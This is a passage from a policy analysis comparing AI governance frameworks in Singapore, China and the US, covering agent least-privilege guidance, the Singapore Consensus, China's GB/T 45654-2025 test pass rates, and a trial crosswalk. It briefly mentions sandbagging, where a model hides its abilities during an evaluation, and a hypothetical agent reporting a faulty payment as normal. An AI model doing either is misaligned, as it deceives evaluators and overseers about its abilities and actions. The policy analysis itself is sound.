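| Least privilege | Limit each agent's tools, and enforce this through authentication and authorisation | Grade levels of trust according to the setting | Strictly limit the agent's operations, and review permissions periodically | Grant only the privileges the task needs, and no administrator privileges |
| Invoice agent | It can log in to the payment system but not the personnel files | It pays bills in one setting and only drafts payments in another | Staff regularly check whether it still needs each permission | It cannot change the approval settings or create user accounts |

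These recommendations are similar but not equivalent. In the terms of NIST's mapping guidance, IMDA's and the ministry's intersect. Both call for minimal access, but only the ministry's summary rules out administrator privileges, and only IMDA's mentions authentication. NIST's is the least similar, because it describes a scale of trust levels but does not require a company to choose the lowest one that works. The Chinese alliance wrote its guide for agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, while IMDA's framework covers agents generally. The entry cites no EU text.

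The practices of Chinese and American companies seem to be closer to each other than the official texts are. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents in isolated environments with network access off by default. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a platform for running agents in isolation, and Huawei Cloud warns customers not to grant permissions with a single click to save time. Alibaba has written an authorisation framework for agents with the American companies Cisco and Okta. A standard for least privilege could build on these practices.

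Agreement is weaker on multi-agent stability. The invoice agent might take instructions from a purchasing agent that has misread an order, and a third agent might then report the payment as normal, even though each had passed its own tests. IMDA notes that coordination between agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. A TC260 research report lists threats such as errors spreading between agents and deadlock when agents conflict. NIST has asked the public for information and plans further reports. The writers see a distinct governance principle taking shape, but the guidance they cite mostly identifies a problem and gives companies little advice on how to deal with it.

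The comparison is also better at finding agreement than conflict, because the writers looked for places where several sources recommend the same thing. Some contributors' organisations, including IMDA, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, wrote documents that the report cites. This probably helped the writers describe those documents accurately, but it also gave them some reason to stress what the documents have in common.

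The word "mandates" also obscures a difference in legal force that matters to companies. It describes both the EU's AI Act, which is law and can lead to fines, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding.

The paper describes its findings as exploratory and says there is less agreement on agents than on more established areas of AI risk. It also acknowledges that it does not cover the retirement of agents or the risk that an agent works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goals.

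The Companion Report is a less precise step towards interoperability than even the 2023 crosswalk with NIST, because it compares documents by principle and does not systematically match their items. It is useful because it covers more countries. Someone comparing Chinese and American rules on agents could use it to find the relevant documents and a first set of headings for the comparison.

### Whether agreement on research is cheap

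A sceptic could say that the contributors agreed because they gave up nothing by doing so. Both editions exclude AI policy research, and the 2026 contributors state that theirs is "not a policy document". A government can support research on risk thresholds for years without accepting one. The contributors themselves describe agreement on research as serving every party "at little to no competitive cost". This makes it easier for rivals to join, but joining then reveals little about what they would accept later.

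The 2026 report further supports this objection. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. If this is right, a better research agenda would leave much of the problem unsolved.

In the Consensus's defence, standards need groundwork. Two governments cannot write a common test for "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation, until researchers agree on what counts as sandbagging and how to detect it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that a common definition of incidents could let countries build reporting systems that work together. Both editions of the Consensus help a little by defining terms such as "AI agent", "control" and "verification", but the definitions are only for use in the reports, with no request that others adopt them.

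Singapore more plausibly created new contacts among companies and officials than among academics. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, so professors did not need Singapore to introduce them. The American and Chinese governments have cooperated far less. The 2026 meeting went beyond the existing academic network by including CAICT and large Chinese companies, but it could not connect the two governments because no US officials took part.

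Few results are visible so far. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) hoped the meeting would be a "launchpad for further technical collaboration" and a bridge to policy discussions. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed offers of funding for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but named no funder, amount or project. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research community, to connect the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

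In the same speech, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. This fits the Consensus's call for outside scrutiny, but she did not present it as a result of the 2025 report. Singapore's joint test of agents with South Korea also fits the agenda but has no clear link to the report. There is no clear public evidence that the report led to a standard. The most definite result of the first meeting is the second, which had wider Chinese participation and included a comparison of agent guidance. That is some evidence for the defence, since the contributors moved from research topics towards practices that a standard could cover.

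Wong's proposed incident-reporting pilot would require more of governments. Like the Consensus, he drew a parallel with aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as accidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He did not attribute the idea for the pilot to the Consensus. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. They would have to tell each other about failures they might prefer to keep quiet.

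## Whether a crosswalk could reach China's frameworks

Singapore and China have already mapped their AI frameworks to each other, but the result does not seem to be public. On 22 November 2026, MDDI announced that the two countries' authorities had completed a joint mapping to support safe and responsible use of AI (Lim, 2026, *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S'pore*). Lim does not name the frameworks, so AI Verify may or may not be one of them. It is also unclear whether officials matched individual items, as in the crosswalks with NIST, or only described the two systems side by side. There is no sign of an official crosswalk between a Chinese framework and the NIST AI RMF.

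### How AI governance reached the bilateral agenda

The mapping came out of the Singapore–China Digital Policy Dialogue, which Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, proposed to Premier Li Qiang in April 2023. The dialogue first met in Beijing in June 2024 and had a work group on AI governance. The two sides made modest commitments to promote mutual learning between companies and research institutions, and to understand each other's governance frameworks better (MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024)).

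AI governance was less prominent at the second meeting, in Chongqing in September 2025, where the main themes were data flows and "digital exchange". In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*, Tan (2025) proposed "digital exchange" as a broad heading to replace AI safety and governance. Tan wanted room to discuss pilot projects with Chinese cities and industrial uses of AI, with AI safety as one possible topic. The AI items in MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025) cover logistics, trade, skills and business uses, not testing or standards.

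China showed interest in testing again that December. In *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Q&A Segment for the Media Wrap-up* (2025), a transcript from another bilateral meeting, Teo said that the AI Verify Foundation had attracted nearly 200 organisations and that China wanted to understand the experience better. She added that the two countries had plenty to discuss about data before they got to AI.

Cooperation sped up in November 2026. On the 18th, IMDA and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) agreed in Beijing to deepen their cooperation on AI governance. Three days later, after Wong met Li, Singapore unveiled AI governance initiatives with China (Low, 2026, *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China*). The mapping was announced the next day at the third Digital Policy Dialogue. The two countries will also promote aligning their AI governance frameworks to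 help companies do business across the border, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *新中加强数码合作 推动跨境数据流动与AI治理* (2026).

The statement on the third dialogue from China's National Data Administration, in Yicai's *中新数字政策对话机制第三次会议在新加坡召开* (2026), covers data flows, smart cities and the mutual recognition of data rules, but doesn't mention the mapping. The omission may reflect the administration's remit, since the CAC regulates generative AI, but it suggests that the mapping matters more to Singapore than to China.

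The day after the dialogue, the two governments announced 29 outcomes at their top bilateral forum. *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum* (Lim, 2026) describes agreements on trade in services and public health, and talks on linking payment systems. *Singapore, China ink 29 new deals at JCBC* (Lim, 2026) adds imports of poultry, pork and eggs from Hainan. Neither article mentions a deal on AI testing or standards, but both cover only some of the 29 outcomes. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang did name AI as a field for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China to expand cooperation with Singapore in technology, digital economy, AI* (2026).

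### What the data guides show

The two countries have a longer record of mapping data rules. Suppose a firm in Shanghai sends customer data to a partner in Singapore. ASEAN has voluntary model clauses for their contract, which companies may adapt. China has a standard contract whose terms the parties may not change and which they must file with the regulator. Singapore led work on a guide comparing the two, so that companies know which terms they still have to negotiate. Tan called it the first mapping of China's frameworks with those of other jurisdictions.

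Tan presented the guide as an achievement in September 2025, but the two sides only completed a draft of what appears to be the same guide in November 2026. ASEAN's digital ministers will probably endorse it at their next meeting, according to CNA's *Singapore-China ties* (2026).

A separate China–Singapore data compliance guide came out in September 2025. The Shenzhen Data Exchange and the Asian Business Law Institute, a Singapore think tank, wrote it as a step-by-step manual for companies subject to both countries' data rules. Tan described it as a "translation tool". Neither organization is a regulator, so following the guide does not guarantee that officials will be satisfied.

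These guides are a good precedent in one respect, because Singapore was able to compare a voluntary template with a compulsory Chinese one without either side having to change its rules. AI frameworks will be harder to compare because they differ more in purpose. Two data contracts serve much the same purpose, whereas AI Verify is a checklist for one system and some Chinese AI documents are closer to a national strategy.

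Singapore and China are piloting mutual recognition of digital apostilles, the certificates that authenticate public documents. But both countries had already joined the international convention on apostilles. An apostille shows only that a document is genuine, whereas an AI certificate would have to show that a system is safe.

### The Chinese documents a crosswalk would face

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is China's nearest equivalent to the NIST AI RMF. Version 2.0, from September 2025, sorts risks by source. Some are inherent in the technology, such as poisoned training data or unexplainable models. Others arise from its use, such as in cyberattacks. A third class covers wider effects on society, including employment and ethics. The framework pairs these risks with technical countermeasures and governance measures for government and industry, and it grades risk by the setting,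 the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use.

Version 2.0 treats loss of human control over AI as a risk and recommends that people keep the ability to intervene in an emergency. It also warns that flaws in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can adapt such a model. But the framework does not bind companies, and it contains no list of evidence like AI Verify's. A crosswalk to it would probably resemble the 2023 crosswalk with NIST, matching broad categories to many partly relevant checks.

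The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. The measures are binding on anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The measures would cover a company that runs a public chatbot, but not one that uses an invoice-paying agent only in its own accounts department.

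The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Providers have to build their own banks of test questions and meet fixed pass rates:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
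| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The last test covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but providers can hardly ignore it because they use it to prepare for the security assessment.

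China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. A Chinese company that follows that standard could therefore use the existing ISO crosswalks to AI Verify and the NIST framework without any new agreement. But the matches are loose, and they cover how a company manages AI, not what a chatbot may say.

### A trial crosswalk

The table below is an unofficial illustration. It matches three requirements of the Chinese standard to AI Verify and the NIST AI RMF for a company that offers a customer-service chatbot in China, Singapore and the United States.

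| GB/T 45654-2025 | AI Verify | NIST AI RMF | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the service regularly and deal with safety problems | Safety 4.3.1 (2023 numbering): monitor the deployed model and keep a log | MANAGE 4.1: carry out a monitoring plan that includes incident response and recovery | Close |
| Test answers against a question bank, with fixed pass rates | Benchmarks and red-teaming, with no pass mark | MEASURE 2.6: evaluate the system regularly for safety risks | Partial |
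| Prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image | None | None | None |

The monitoring row would save the most work. If the chatbot starts giving customers dangerous advice about a product, the company needs a way to notice, someone to fix it and a record of what happened. One procedure and one log could serve all three frameworks. The company would still have to add some items for NIST's framework, which also covers users' appeals, overrides and decommissioning, and check each country's legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Tan argued in September 2026 that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting despite their different regulatory approaches, according to Lee.

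For testing, the company could reuse its software, staff and method of recording results. It could also attach a Chinese test result to its AI Verify report as evidence. A Singapore test result would rarely meet China's requirements, since AI Verify does not require 2,000 questions or a 90% pass rate, and a test written for Singapore would not cover all 31 Chinese risks. The content of the Chinese questions also limits how useful a pass is abroad. The Chinese developer Baichuan, for example, has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China.

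The political content row has no match in NIST's Generative AI Profile, so it saves no compliance work. A company that reads it before building a chatbot will at least know to budget for separate filters and tests. The Chinese standard puts subversion in the same group as terrorism, violence and obscenity, but the NIST profile does cover violent and obscene content, so a careful crosswalk would have to split the group.

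Political content can also put the company in a conflict that no mapping can resolve. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it counted their repetition of Chinese government narratives as a failing. Behaviour that helps a model pass in China could therefore count against it in the United States.

Chinese companies would probably benefit most from a crosswalk like this. Alibaba or ByteDance could reuse parts of their CAC filings for customers in Singapore. American developers have less to gain because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China.

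### What comparative studies have found

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) provides the best evidence on overlap between the two countries. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and extracted 430 passages, which they sorted by type of risk and approach to governance. Two researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

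| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Transparency to users, reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders |
| Moderate | Robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity | Auditing, licensing or registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, input controls, liability, pilots and testbeds |

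The two countries thus agree more about the risks than about how to address them. This is a problem for a crosswalk, which mostly matches things companies have to do. The weak overlap on risk assessments is a particular problem because much of the NIST framework is about assessing risk.

A moderate rating can also hide large differences. For example, both countries want developers to evaluate models before release, but the American documents emphasise whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, while Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive content. A safety benchmark from CAICT, the ministry think tank, did include hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of benchmark tests whether a model will talk about a dangerous chemical, but not how much it would help someone make it.

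Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents before TC260 published the first version of its framework, and version 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control in more depth. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The weak rating for privacy may partly reflect the choice of documents, which did not include China's main privacy law. The findings are a reasonable guide to where a mapping might work, but someone would have to redo the comparison with current texts.

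*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations University, compares AI safety governance in China, Singapore, South Korea and the UK across three sectors: self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. It does not cover the United States. For each country, it examines objectives, regulators, ethics, binding measures, targeted frameworks, technical standards and key risks. Its recommendations include creating a global benchmark for AI safety and security and giving priority to interoperable security standards.

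All four members of the Chinese research team worked for CAICT, and the funding came from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that the US government has blacklisted. CAICT's involvement probably made the study better informed about Chinese practice. But both organisations stand to gain if other countries accept Chinese standards more readily, so the study's case for interoperability needs independent support. The study's choice of sectors also limits its use here, because rules for self-driving cars reveal little about whether AI Verify's checks on a chatbot correspond to China's.

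### The obstacles

The difference in legal force is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a crosswalk can include both voluntary and compulsory items if it tells companies which are law. The ASEAN–China data guide also sets voluntary terms beside compulsory ones. The difference still matters to companies, since ignoring AI Verify has little consequence but a company that ignores China's generative AI rules may have to close its service. Chin and colleagues point out that a voluntary standard can also become compulsory over time, because governments may cite it in legislation.

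Translation could cause more errors. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", while AI Verify treats them as separate principles. The official English title of GB/T 45654-2025 refers to "security requirements", but an American translation of its 2024 predecessor used "safety requirements". Someone who matched by title could put the whole document under the wrong principle. Matching each item by what a company has to do would avoid this. The 2024 text called on providers to keep training and inference (running the finished model) in separate environments to prevent leaks, which belongs under security. Monitoring a chatbot for harmful advice belongs under safety. This is slow, but Singapore has plenty of officials who read both languages.

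Political content is the hardest obstacle. Leaving the rows on political content blank would be honest, and it would let the two sides get on with the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly recommend that US–China talks on technical standards stick to commercial product safety, such as reliability and robustness. But a reader who sees a long list of matches might conclude that the Chinese and Singaporean rules are broadly equivalent. Singapore could reduce this risk by listing the unmatched items prominently, which it has not done in its crosswalks with NIST. Beijing might object to a document that singles out its content rules.

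A crosswalk requires access only to documents, and the main Chinese ones are public. Joint testing would be harder, because foreign testers may struggle to get access to Chinese systems. Chinese documents tend to present outside auditing as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves, whereas American ones present independence as an advantage. Joint testing could still begin without special access, because many leading Chinese models have open weights and Singapore can run them on its own computers. This would not work for closed models or for the filters that a company adds to its public service, which the Chinese rules are often about.

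American reluctance would matter most if Singapore wanted NIST to take part. At a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October 2026, the US stressed work with like-minded partners while China and the UN called for global coordination, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同 美重伙伴合作 联合国中国倡全球协调* (2026). But Singapore doesn't need American permission to compare AI Verify with a Chinese text, or even with the public NIST framework. Washington could still use its chip controls to put pressure on Singapore over the work, and it would be more likely to object if Singapore presented the result as a step towards accepting Chinese certificates. Singapore could test how strongly either power objects, at little risk, by publishing the mapping it has already finished only as a reference for companies.
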